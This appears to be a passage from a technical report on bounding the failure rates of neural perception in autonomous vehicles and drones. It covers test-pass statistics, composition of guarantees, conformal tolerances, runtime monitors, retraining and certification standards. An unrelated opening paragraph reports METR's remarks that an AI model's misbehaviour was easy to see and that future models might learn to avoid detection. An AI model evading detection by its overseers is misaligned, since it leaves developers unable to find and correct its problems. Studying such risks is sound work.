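METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

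## Carrying a tested claim into the proof of the system

The braking proof requires the network to meet its contract in every episode, but the 3,000 passes show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the violation rate is at most 1 in 1,000 episodes. If an engineer entered the contract into the proof as a premise that always holds, a single violation would make that premise false, and the proof would then support no conclusion about any episode.

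The engineer can avoid this by applying the proof to one episode at a time. If every report in an episode is within 2 metres, and the brakes and road are as the proof assumes, the car doesn't hit the one ahead in that episode. A collision can therefore happen only in an episode where the network violated its contract, so collisions are at most as frequent as violations. The engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 episode in 1,000 ends in a collision. Both numbers are the same as in the bound on the violation rate, because the bound on collisions is correct whenever that bound is correct.

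The true collision rate may be much lower, since many violations, such as underestimates, do no harm.

Some proofs can't be split into episodes like this. Suppose the controller used each stop to update its estimate of how strong the brakes are. A bad report in one episode could then cause a collision in a later one, and the engineer would need a violation rate for the whole series of stops.

### Combining the rates of two parts

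The proof also assumes that full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. Suppose tests show that the brakes do this in at least 99.9 per cent of episodes, again with 95 per cent confidence. Then, on average, at most 1 in 1,000 episodes contains a network failure and at most 1 contains a brake failure, so at most 2 contain either.

In general, if two guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they hold together with probability at least

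*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

For the car, this gives 99.8 per cent. The rule holds for any relationship between the failures, because it allows for the worst case, in which the two parts never fail in the same episode. Assuming independence would raise the figure only to 99.8001 per cent.

The confidence level also falls, because each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong could be 10 per cent, which leaves 90 per cent confidence in the combined claim. If the two sets of tests are independent, the confidence is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent. To restore it to 95 per cent, the testers could calculate each bound at 97.5 per cent confidence, which takes about 3,700 passes for each part instead of 3,000.

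These losses grow with the number of parts. If 20 parts each had the same test record as the brakes, those records would support the claim that all 20 work together in at least 98 per cent of episodes, but with only 36 per cent confidence, even if the sets of tests were independent. To claim 99.9 per cent for all 20 working together, with 95 per cent confidence, each part would need about 120,000 passes.

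Both rates also have to describe the same episodes. If the testers tried the brakes only in an empty car on a level track, their rate doesn't apply to a loaded car going downhill. The engineer can avoid this by testing the network and brakes together. If neither fails in 3,000 joint episodes, the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the pair has a success rate of at least 99.9 per cent, which is a stronger claim than combining separate results would allow. Separate tests are more useful when the parts come from different suppliers, or when only one of them is likely to change.

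A contract's assumption needs a probability as well. Suppose nine in ten braking episodes happen at night, and the network is wrong in 1 per cent of the daylight ones. The network's contract assumes daylight, so every night episode satisfies it automatically, and the contract holds in 99.9 per cent of all episodes. But the assumption holds in only 10 per cent, so the rule guarantees accurate reports in only 9.9 per cent (0.999 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.099).

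### Rates per frame and per episode

A supplier might report that a network breaks its contract in at most 0.1 per cent of frames. This is not equivalent to the 99.9 per cent in the calculation above, which was for whole episodes.

A car that approaches at just under 4 metres per second takes about 15 seconds to stop behind the stationary car, and the network makes 300 reports in that time. By the same rule, all 300 are accurate with probability at least

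1 − 300 × 0.001 = 0.7.

The supplier's figure therefore guarantees only 70 per cent of such episodes. Combined with the brakes, the guarantee is 69.9 per cent, not 99.8.

The true share of good episodes could be higher, at 74 per cent if the frames were independent and 99.9 per cent if violations always filled a whole episode. For episodes of 1,000 frames (50 seconds), the supplier's figure does not guarantee that any episode is good.

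To guarantee that 99.9 per cent of the 300-frame episodes are free of violations, the violation rate per frame would have to be at most 1 in 300,000. Supporting that limit with 95 per cent confidence takes about 900,000 independent frames without a violation. Testing whole episodes supports the guarantee directly, at the same confidence, with 3,000 independent episodes without a violation.

### Proofs, tests and assumptions in one calculation

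ScenicProver, the tool built by Vin and colleagues, automates this bookkeeping. It gives every contract a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, and the bound can come from three kinds of evidence:

- A formal proof gives a bound of 1 if Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts it, and 0 otherwise.
- Tests give a Clopper-Pearson bound, calculated from the number of simulated runs in which the contract held.
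- For an assumption, the user enters a probability and a confidence level, and the tool takes them as correct.

The tool combines contracts for different parts by the rule above and multiplies their confidence levels. It can also divide the runs by a condition, such as clear weather. If a share *a* of runs meets the condition, and the bounds are *p*₁ for those runs and *p*₂ for the rest, the overall bound is

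*ap*₁ + (1 − *a*)*p*₂.

When a proof covers the first group, *p*₁ is 1 and the testers can spend all their time on the second.

Vin and colleagues tried this on a simulated emergency braking system with three distance sensors. They assumed that the radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. They assumed nothing about the camera's accuracy. The system uses the median of the three readings, which always lies between any two of them. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is too, whatever the camera's reading. This proof covers 35 per cent of the simulated scenes.

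They spent 8 hours simulating the other 65 per cent, which gave a lower bound of 95.59 per cent on the share of runs in which the distance estimate stays accurate throughout. They assumed that the brakes work as specified in 99 per cent of runs, so the rule gave 94.59 per cent for the whole car, with 99.8 per cent confidence. When they tested the sensors and median filter as one unit for 8 hours, without using the proof, the result for the car was 91.55 per cent. Both figures depend on the same assumption about the brakes, so the lower one doesn't come from a test of the complete car.

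The difference of 3 percentage points probably exaggerates the benefit of dividing the scenes. If the simulated sensors meet their guarantees, the easy 35 per cent of scenes have no violations, and both analyses should find about the same overall violation rate. Testing without the proof found violations in 220 of 3,594 runs, or 6.1 per cent. The other analysis found violations in 197 of 3,643 runs from the harder scenes. That is about 3.6 per cent of all scenes if the easy ones have none.

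Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. The simulated sensors may have broken their guarantees in some easy scenes, or the two analyses may have differed in some other way. If both had found a rate of 3.6 per cent, the proof would have improved the bound by only about 0.2 percentage points. An assessor could investigate by counting the violations in the easy scenes of the first analysis, where there should be none.

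The second example gives a cleaner comparison. A simulated drone had to fly along a wall without coming within a metre of the wall or the floor, and had to keep approaching either one when far from it. A proof covered the 53 per cent of scenes with good satellite reception and light wind. Neither analysis recorded a violation in 8 hours.

| | Simulated passes | Passes supplied by the proof | Lower bound at 99.9% confidence |
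|---|---|---|---|
| Whole drone tested | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Proof and tests combined | 1,738 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

The proof more than doubled the number of passes, which lowered the limit on the failure rate from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent.

These results depend on assumptions that no confidence level covers. The calculation treats the sensor guarantees as certain, although in a real car they would be a manufacturer's claims. Because of the assumption about the brakes, no amount of sensor testing can raise the figure for the car above 99 per cent. That 99 per cent could also be in the wrong units. The brakes' contract covers a whole run, but someone testing brakes would naturally measure failures per application. If the figure were per application and a run had ten applications, the brakes' guarantee would fall to 90 per cent.

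Vin and colleagues also assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. This hardly matters for two bounds at 99.9 per cent confidence, since the combined confidence is about 99.8 per cent with or without independence. An error shared by both sets of tests would be more serious. For example, if the same simulator produced both sets, a mistake in how it models rain could make both bounds wrong.

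Both examples simulated sensor readings by adding errors to true values, and no neural network processed any images. The examples show that the accounting works, but they don't show that a real camera network is safe.

### From an error table to a closed loop

The composition rule treats any violation as a failure of the whole system. This suits the braking car, where one bad report can cause a collision. It is too strict for an aircraft that estimates its position hundreds of times while taxiing, because the controller can often correct a mistake at the next step.

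Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how such mistakes accumulate in TaxiNet. They used error tables from all 11,108 of Boeing's images, which divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three. As in Watson and colleagues' later study, they replaced the camera and network with a random choice made according to these tables, and used a simple model to predict how the aircraft would move. The model checker PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft would break its limit on position or heading within a given number of steps.

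The table shows the probabilities for heading.

| True heading | Images | Judged straight | Judged left | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The size of this model depends on the number of bands, not on the size of the network or the number of pixels. PRISM evaluated a query about 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

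Like Watson and colleagues' calculation, this one assumes that errors at different steps are independent. A two-step example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

At the first step, TaxiNet classifies the heading as left (probability 0.304) and the position as central (probability 0.842). Both happen with probability 0.256, and the controller then turns right. The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right. If the controller turns right again, the aircraft exceeds the heading limit. This usually requires TaxiNet to classify the heading as left again (probability 0.107) and the position as central (probability 0.339). The chance of this sequence is about 0.9 per cent, and other sequences bring the total to about 1 per cent.

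But if a heading error at the first step always recurred at the second, because its cause was still in view, the 0.107 would become 1. The same published probabilities would then give a total of about 10 per cent, ten times as high. A table of error frequencies can't distinguish between these cases, because it doesn't record the order of the images.

Păsăreanu and colleagues make two further simplifying assumptions. They treat errors in position and heading as independent, though they note that a table for each pair would be more precise. They also assume that the images are independent samples from a distribution that stays the same in use, which the earlier comparison of bright and dark images puts in doubt.

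Because the measured frequencies may differ from the true ones, they also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure. This was much slower, and they could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. These intervals still leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never judged the aircraft to be right of centre in the 398 images taken from far left, so the calculation treats that error as impossible. If the images were independent, 398 images without the error would still be consistent with a probability of up to about 0.75 per cent.

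The same study added a check on values inside the network to reject images that TaxiNet was likely to misjudge. The check accepted 82.1 per cent of the images, and on those TaxiNet's heading accuracy rose from 70 to 76 per cent. When the check rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, this would happen about once in 30 million attempts. But in bad light the check might reject ten successive images for the same reason, so the system could give up far more often.

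### Intervals and a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build the uncertainty into the model. They divide the possible states into small tiles, measure the perception errors in each, and give every error probability a confidence interval instead of a single value. Each combination of probabilities within the intervals defines a different model, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of success across all of them.

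Their first example was a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. They used 576 tiles and collected 200 position estimates in each. The guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69 per cent for a distant starting point to 84 per cent for one near the target. The vehicle succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs under the same conditions. The bound is low partly because the model allows the worst probabilities in every tile and lets the vehicle move from a tile to any other it might conceivably reach.

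Tile size also affects the bound. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed probability was 3.6 per cent with tiles 1 unit wide and 99.98 per cent with tiles half a unit wide. The 69 to 84 per cent in the main results also came from half-unit tiles, so an assessor would need to know what else differed before relying on either figure.

Peper and colleagues then ask whether the model still applies in a new environment. For each tile, they start with a uniform prior over the possible error probabilities and update it with data from the new environment. They draw many sets of probabilities from the posterior and count how many fall entirely within the original intervals. If 780 out of 1,000 do, they are 78 per cent confident that the tile's intervals still hold. They use the median confidence across tiles as the score for the whole environment.

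Four sets of data from the original environment scored between 65 and 78 per cent. Ten environments with a strong bias in the position estimates all scored 0. The vehicle's success rate in those ten fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, so the check detected very large changes. The researchers excluded smaller biases because they couldn't determine whether the original model still covered them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the check would detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a rise that would matter for the braking car.

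The median is also a weak basis for a claim about the whole system. It can be high even if the model is wrong in nearly half the tiles, and the vehicle may have to pass through those tiles. The guarantee for the new environment applies only if the intervals hold in every tile. Even if each of the 576 tiles conformed with probability 99.9 per cent, the composition rule would guarantee only a 42 per cent chance that they all did.

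The original intervals have the same problem. The published algorithm divides the permitted error among the possible estimates in a tile, but not among the tiles, so its 95 per cent confidence applies to one tile at a time. An engineer could correct this by using a higher confidence level for each tile, which would widen the intervals and lower the guaranteed probability of success.

Wider intervals make it more likely that a new environment fits the model, but they weaken the model's guarantees. Peper and colleagues found this trade-off in both of their examples. The second was the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from images. For a car already near the top and moving at full speed, the guaranteed probability of reaching the top was 99.91 per cent, but this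 is a much easier task than starting from the valley floor.

### Choosing the tolerance from the tests

The methods so far start with a set of possible errors and measure how often each one occurs, whereas conformal prediction takes an acceptable violation rate and finds the error tolerance that achieves it.

For the braking network, the testers would record the largest error in each of the 3,000 episodes and sort these errors from smallest to largest. To allow a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, they would take the 2,998th value, which is the third largest, as the tolerance. If that value is 1.4 metres, the largest error in the next episode is at most 1.4 metres with probability at least 99.9 per cent. The controller's margin could then be 2.4 metres instead of 3, so the car could brake slightly later.

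The reasoning requires only that the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The next episode's largest error is then equally likely to take any of the 3,001 places in the ranking. It falls in one of the lowest 2,998 with probability 2,998/3,001, or just over 99.9 per cent.

This 99.9 per cent is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure. It does not establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that this particular tolerance has a violation rate of at most 0.1 per cent. Two of the 3,000 episodes had errors above the tolerance, so the upper bound on its violation rate at that confidence is 0.21 per cent. To claim a bound of 0.1 per cent at the same confidence, the testers would have to use the largest of the 3,000 errors as the tolerance.

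*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses different tolerances in different regions. A camera may be accurate in one part of a track and poor in another, and a single tolerance would have to cover the worst part.

1. They divide the possible states into *M* regions, using one set of recorded runs.
2. With other runs, they find the largest error that each run makes in each region and calculate a tolerance for that region. If the whole run may break a tolerance with probability *α*, each region gets a share of *α*/*M*.
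3. A verification tool calculates every state the car could reach at each step if all errors stayed within these tolerances.

By the composition rule, a new run stays within all the tolerances with probability at least 1 − *α*. Whenever it does, the proof in step 3 ensures the car stays within the calculated states. The probability bound holds even if errors are correlated from one step to the next, because the method uses the largest error in each run rather than treating each step as a separate test. This avoids the main weakness of the TaxiNet calculation.

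They tested the method on the mountain car with *α* set to 5 per cent and compared it with an earlier method that uses a different tolerance at each time step. The table gives the largest set of states the tool had to allow for over 90 steps. A smaller set means a more precise guarantee. The figures for three and seven regions come from the combination of search method and scoring rule that gave the smallest set overall.

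| Tolerances | Largest set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One for all states | 0.939 | 18 minutes |
| One for each time step | 0.225 | 17 minutes |
| Three regions | 0.203 | 35 minutes |
| Seven regions | 0.115 | 87 minutes |

Using seven regions roughly halved the size of the set compared with the earlier method, but took five times as long. More regions also need more data, because each one gets a smaller share of the permitted violations. With seven regions and a total violation rate of 0.1 per cent, the braking project would need at least 6,999 episodes to calculate any tolerance.

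Waite and colleagues used separate runs to choose the regions and to calculate the tolerances, so they didn't fit the regions to the data behind the guarantee. But they tried 24 combinations of search method, scoring rule and number of regions. An engineer who picks the tightest of the 24 results should check it on fresh runs.

Exchangeability fails if anything that affects the errors changes. In this study, the network was trained on images with altered contrast, and the researchers calculated the tolerances from blurred ones. That was valid because the guarantee was also for blurred images, but the guarantee would not cover fog. The recorded runs must also come from the same controller as future ones.

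Even a narrower choice of starting points affects the guarantee. The runs started from positions across a range, but the sets in the table cover only starts in the middle fifth of that range. If all the violations happened in runs that started there, the violation rate for those runs would be 25 per cent rather than 5.

### How the guarantees compare

The table compares what an engineer can conclude from each method.

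| Study | Evidence from tests | Conclusion about the system | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vin and colleagues | Passes and failures of whole simulated runs | A minimum probability of meeting the contract, with a confidence level | The assumed figures are right |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | How often each perception error occurs | An estimated probability of failure, with confidence intervals only for very short runs | Errors are independent from step to step |
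| Peper and colleagues | A range for the frequency of each error | The lowest probability of success within those ranges, and a degree of belief that they hold elsewhere | All the ranges hold at once, and errors are independent from step to step |
| Waite and colleagues | The largest error in each region of each run | A minimum probability that the whole run stays within a calculated set of states | Future runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones |

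For the braking car, the simple calculation from 3,000 complete episodes is the easiest to defend, because an episode is short, the contract covers all of it, and errors within it may be correlated. Combined with the separately tested brakes, it gives a limit of 2 collisions per 1,000 episodes, with about 90 per cent confidence, if the road is dry and the other assumptions hold. At that limit, a driver with 50 such episodes a year would still have an average of one collision every ten years. A manufacturer would probably want a much lower limit, which requires more passes or another safeguard, such as a radar that can also trigger the brakes.

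## Keeping the claim valid in operation and after a change

The limit on the braking car's collision rate applies only while the car has the same network, a working camera, daylight, and roads like those the testers sampled. All of these can change once the cars are in use, so engineers can add a monitor, a separate program that raises an alarm when it finds signs that the network's outputs are unreliable. The alarm triggers a fallback, a simpler way of keeping the car safe.

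### What a monitor can check

A monitor can check the contract directly if the car has a second way to measure the true value. Suppose the braking car also has a radar accurate to within 0.5 metres. A report that is more than 2 metres out must differ from the radar's reading by more than 1.5 metres, so an alarm set at that difference catches every violation as long as the radar stays that accurate. The alarm also goes off for some errors between 1 and 2 metres, which the contract allows.

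In a simulation, the true values are always available. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta checked whether a driving program's estimates of other cars' positions were within 2 metres of the true positions. They found violations of this limit that could have caused a crash but did not.

On the road, the true distance to the car ahead may be known only after the braking car has stopped. A parking sensor can then measure the remaining gap, and adding the distance the wheels have covered since each earlier report gives the true distance at the time of that report. This is too late to prevent a collision, but every ordinary stop can add a checked episode to the record.

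Without a second measurement, a monitor has to rely on indirect signs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort such monitors by what they look for:

- conditions outside those the system was designed for, such as darkness when the contract assumes daylight
- inputs unlike the training data, such as an unusually blurred image
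- patterns in the network's internal values or outputs that tend to accompany errors.

### What the fallback needs

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives the example of switching from an advanced controller to a basic one. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, list other options, such as making a controlled stop, or slowing down and asking the driver to take over.

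The braking car's fallback could be to brake fully until it stops, but this works only if the alarm comes early enough. If the alarm comes one report late, the car may have travelled another metre, so the controller's margin has to be 4 metres instead of 3.

The switch to the fallback needs testing too. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes two monitors for automated vehicles and an automatic switch to a fallback, but the initial evaluation covered only the monitors.

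### The miss rate becomes a premise

Suppose the network violates its contract in a share *p* of episodes, and the monitor misses a share *m* of those violations. If the fallback always works, the car is exposed to violations in a share *pm* of episodes. If the fallback fails in a share *f* of the cases where it is needed, the figure rises to

*p*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*].

If *p* is 0.1 per cent and *m* is 10 per cent, a perfect fallback leaves 1 episode in 10,000 exposed, and a fallback that fails 5 per cent of the time leaves about 1.45 in 10,000.

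The proof now depends on the monitor's miss rate, *m*, which needs its own evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *m* is at most 10 per cent, the testers need about 29 violations, all of them caught. A network with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 29,000 episodes to produce that many. The testers could instead run the network and monitor together for 30,000 episodes. If no violation got past the monitor, that would support the limit of 1 in 10,000 directly, with 95 per cent confidence instead of the 90 per cent from combining two bounds.

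Waiting for natural violations therefore does not reduce the amount of testing needed. Testers can instead provoke violations, for example by dazzling the camera, but the measured miss rate then applies only to violations of that kind.

### Miss rates measured in 2025 and 2026

A monitor can reach a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything, so its false alarms also matter. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures that cover both. Dario and colleagues simplify them to shares of all images: safety gain (errors the monitor rejects), residual hazard (errors it accepts) and availability cost (correct outputs it rejects).

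They tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds runways in simulated landing images. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 images. With all three monitors, errors that went uncaught made up 10.5 per cent of all images (the residual hazard), and correct outputs that were rejected made up 31.1 per cent (the availability cost). The monitors therefore caught 48 per cent of the errors but also rejected 39 per cent of the correct outputs. They rejected about two-fifths of the images in total, and the error rate among those they accepted was only slightly lower, at 17.7 per cent.

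In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a network that detects road users by lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances in many directions. Their monitor is designed to flag any frame in which the network missed an object, using the network's internal values over several frames. The table compares their results with those of the runway study and of a monitor that Yang and Wang tested on simulated pedestrians.

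| Monitor | Errors missed | False alarms on correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Wang, written rule | 2 of 31 runs (6%) | 0 of 100 runs |
| Dario and colleagues, three monitors | 52% | 39% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, standard threshold | 34% | 37% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, set to catch 95% | 5% | 76% |

Yang and Wang's rule requires the network to detect a pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. The rule missed two of the 31 failures because it did not cover cases where the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. With so few failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 19 per cent. Yang and Wang also designed the scenarios that produced these failures to be difficult, so the miss rate could differ for other kinds of failure.

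The other two monitors would be unusable in the braking car. At 20 reports a second, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm every five seconds on average.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs also miss the failures that networks often make on familiar ones. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied a network that found 64.3 per cent of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. Three detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised this only to about 65 per cent in the photographs they accepted, while a monitor trained on the network's mistakes raised it to 84.5 per cent. On six sets of unusual images, including sketches, tattoos and bad weather, the same monitor raised the average only from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. It therefore helped less on images unlike those it was trained on, where ordinary test results are also a poor guide.

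A monitor may not need access to the network's internal values. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) found that monitors using only externally visible information predicted errors at least as well as those using internal values. This is useful to a manufacturer that buys its network from a supplier. But after the best of these monitors rejected the riskiest 20 per cent of frames for a lane-mapping network, about 33 per cent of the remaining frames still had errors above the researchers' limit.

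### After retraining

Retraining can change a network's output on any input, including those that the old version handled correctly. The tests that the old version passed therefore do not, by themselves, support a claim about the new version.

The monitor can also go out of date. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, used recordings of robot arms to test monitors that predict which runs will fail. They measured how often a monitor rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one, where guessing scores 0.5. The score fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after the robot switched to another task and to a network retrained for that task. Refitting part of the monitor after every run raised the score to 0.66, but this requires someone to record whether each run succeeded.

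The old passes are still useful if the new network behaves almost exactly like the old one. Suppose the new network breaks its contract in some episode. Either the old network would have broken it too, or the two networks gave different outputs. If they differ in a share *d* of episodes in use, then

new violation rate ≤ old violation rate + *d*.

The engineer can measure *d* without knowing any true distances, by running both networks on the same recordings from operation and counting the episodes in which their outputs differ. If none of 3,000 independent episodes shows a difference, *d* is at most 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Adding the old limit of 0.1 per cent gives a limit of 0.2 per cent on the new violation rate, with 90 per cent confidence. These limits hold only if the engineer did not use those recordings for retraining, because the two networks might agree more often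 on them than on new ones.

Recordings can replace closed-loop tests if the new network gives the same outputs on them as the old one, because the car would then have braked at the same moments and the camera would have recorded the same images. Otherwise, recordings are usually a poor substitute.

The bound counts every difference as a possible new violation, even when the new network has corrected a mistake. If the networks differ in 60 of the 3,000 episodes, the limit rises above 2 per cent. The engineer can lower it by finding the true distances for only those 60. If the new network met its contract in all of them, none of the 3,000 episodes contains both a difference and a violation, and the limit returns to 0.2 per cent. This holds for the recorded images, but after the first difference the new network might have driven the car differently. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning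 Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) presents a system for testing successive versions of a model with statistical guarantees and studies how much labelling such tests need.

### Why distances need a tolerance

Two networks will almost never output exactly the same distance. One might give 27.31 metres and the other 27.34, so *d* would be close to 100 per cent if every difference counted. The engineer therefore has to ignore differences up to some tolerance *t*.

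If the old report is within 2 − *t* metres of the true distance, and the new report is within *t* metres of the old one, the new report is within 2 metres of the true distance. The bound must therefore use the old violation rate for the stricter limit of 2 − *t*. With *t* at 0.5 metres, the testers would have to rescore the original 3,000 episodes with a limit of 1.5 metres. If some fail, the engineer could instead relax the new network's contract to 2.5 metres and increase the braking margin to 3.5.

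Small differences can also change when the car brakes. At top speed, the distance falls by 1 metre between reports, so a steady difference of 0.3 metres would change which report starts the braking in about 30 per cent of episodes. The images after that would no longer match the recording. The engineer then needs closed-loop tests of the new network, or an argument that braking a twentieth of a second earlier or later doesn't affect its accuracy.

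The engineer should compare each new version with the version that passed the original tests. If the engineer compares it only with the previous one, the differences add up. After ten updates, each with *d* at 0.1 per cent, the limit would be 1.1 per cent.

### Reusing evidence in a new context

The network may stay the same while its operating conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a driverless car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs, and extend it to cover a separate failure rate for each season.

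In their example, the assessor is 80 per cent sure that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. The assessor wants to show that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000. They report 84.4 per cent confidence in this claim after 200 summer scenarios without a failure, and 89.9 per cent after adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that the winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

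These confidence figures appear to be too high. The following prior satisfies all the stated beliefs:

| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |

With this prior, 1,000 winter passes and 200 summer passes give 84.7 per cent confidence, so the lowest possible confidence cannot be 89.9 per cent. The 200 summer passes alone give 82.7 per cent. The winter passes are then worth about 160 summer passes, close to the published estimate, but add only 2 percentage points of confidence.

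More winter driving soon stops raising the confidence. With 200 summer passes, it peaks at about 86 per cent after some 2,200 winter passes, then falls to 76 per cent after 10,000. It falls because a very long clean winter record fits best with the last row of the table, in which the car never fails in winter but fails too often in summer. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020. A car with 69 million miles in one city still needed much more testing in a second city to show that it was 100 times safer than human drivers there.

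The method depends on the belief that the new context is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support this belief by noting that 14 per cent of winter scenarios have adverse conditions, compared with 9 per cent of summer ones. But the summer conditions could be harder for this car. Suppose adverse conditions are mostly rain in winter and mostly glare in summer, and the car fails in 0.5 per cent of adverse winter scenarios, 1 per cent of adverse summer ones and no others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.07 per cent in winter and 0.09 per cent in summer. An assessor therefore needs evidence of how often each condition occurs and how often the car fails in it.

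The framework also assumes that the car itself has not changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

### Staged deployment

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that only large-scale use can provide enough evidence that a self-driving car is safe, but large-scale use is hard to justify without that evidence. Staged deployment starts with a few cars and allows more only after those have operated safely. Salako and Muhammad describe a version by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, which links each stage to a conservative bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited time ahead.

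Suppose the braking car's manufacturer wants each stage to have a 90 per cent chance of finishing without a violation. Under the uniform prior used earlier, 3,000 passes allow a first stage of about 333 episodes. About 80 cars would produce that many in a month if each had 50 braking episodes a year. If all 333 pass, the next stage can have 370. After 22 such stages, the record would exceed 30,000 passes.

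However, the chance of reaching 30,000 without a violation is only 3,001 in 30,001, or about 10 per cent. Staging lets the manufacturer stop after an early violation, when 80 cars are on the road instead of 80,000, but it doesn't make the network any safer.

This works only if someone notices the violations. Most cause no collision, so a manufacturer that counts only collisions could expand the fleet while the network regularly breaks its contract. Each stage also has to resemble the next, but expansion often brings new cities and weather. A summer with 80 cars in a dry city provides little evidence about winter in a wet one. If the manufacturer retrains the network between stages, it has to show that the earlier passes still apply to the retrained network.

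Staging gives little protection against a fault that appears in every car at once, like the leap-year fault described earlier.

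## What certification rules and safety cases accept as evidence

Regulators and standards bodies had rules for software long before anyone wanted to certify a trained network. These rules differ in how much a record of passed tests counts as evidence.

### Rules written for ordinary software

Aviation regulators judge aircraft software by the standard DO-178C. It has five levels, A to E, and the more harm a failure could do, the more checking the software needs. Engineers write down what the software must do, derive tests from those requirements, and measure how much of the code the tests ran. If no test ran a piece of code, the engineers may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may do something nobody asked for.

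At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program brakes if the camera or the radar detects a close car and the system is switched on. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Camera detects a close car | Radar detects a close car | System on | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
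| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |

The first two rows differ only in the camera, the second and third only in the radar, and the first and last only in the switch.

These tests do not give a failure rate, because engineers choose them to cover the requirements and the boundary values where mistakes are common. The 3/*n* rule requires tests drawn at random from the use distribution. Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C's warning that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so a safety assessment can't use the level like a hardware failure rate.

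They take this as a rejection of statistical estimates for software, in the dispute over failure rates described earlier. But the other passage they quote is narrower. It gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as the structure of the code or the rate at which defects are found, because the available methods were not trustworthy. A failure rate measured on randomly drawn tests is a different kind of estimate.

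According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not accept a careful development process as the only protection against an error that disables all the flight controls at once. EASA promotes separately developed versions of the software, although such versions tend to fail on the same inputs. In a 1997 analysis using data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, Hatton found that three versions with a majority vote were still 5 to 9 times better on average than one.

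IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment, accepts statistical evidence. It recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for validating software at the highest of its four safety integrity levels (SILs). According to the standard, however, such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. An advisory annex gives the failure-free history that existing software needs for each level. The table shows the figures for 95 per cent confidence.

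| Level | Failures per demand | Demands without failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
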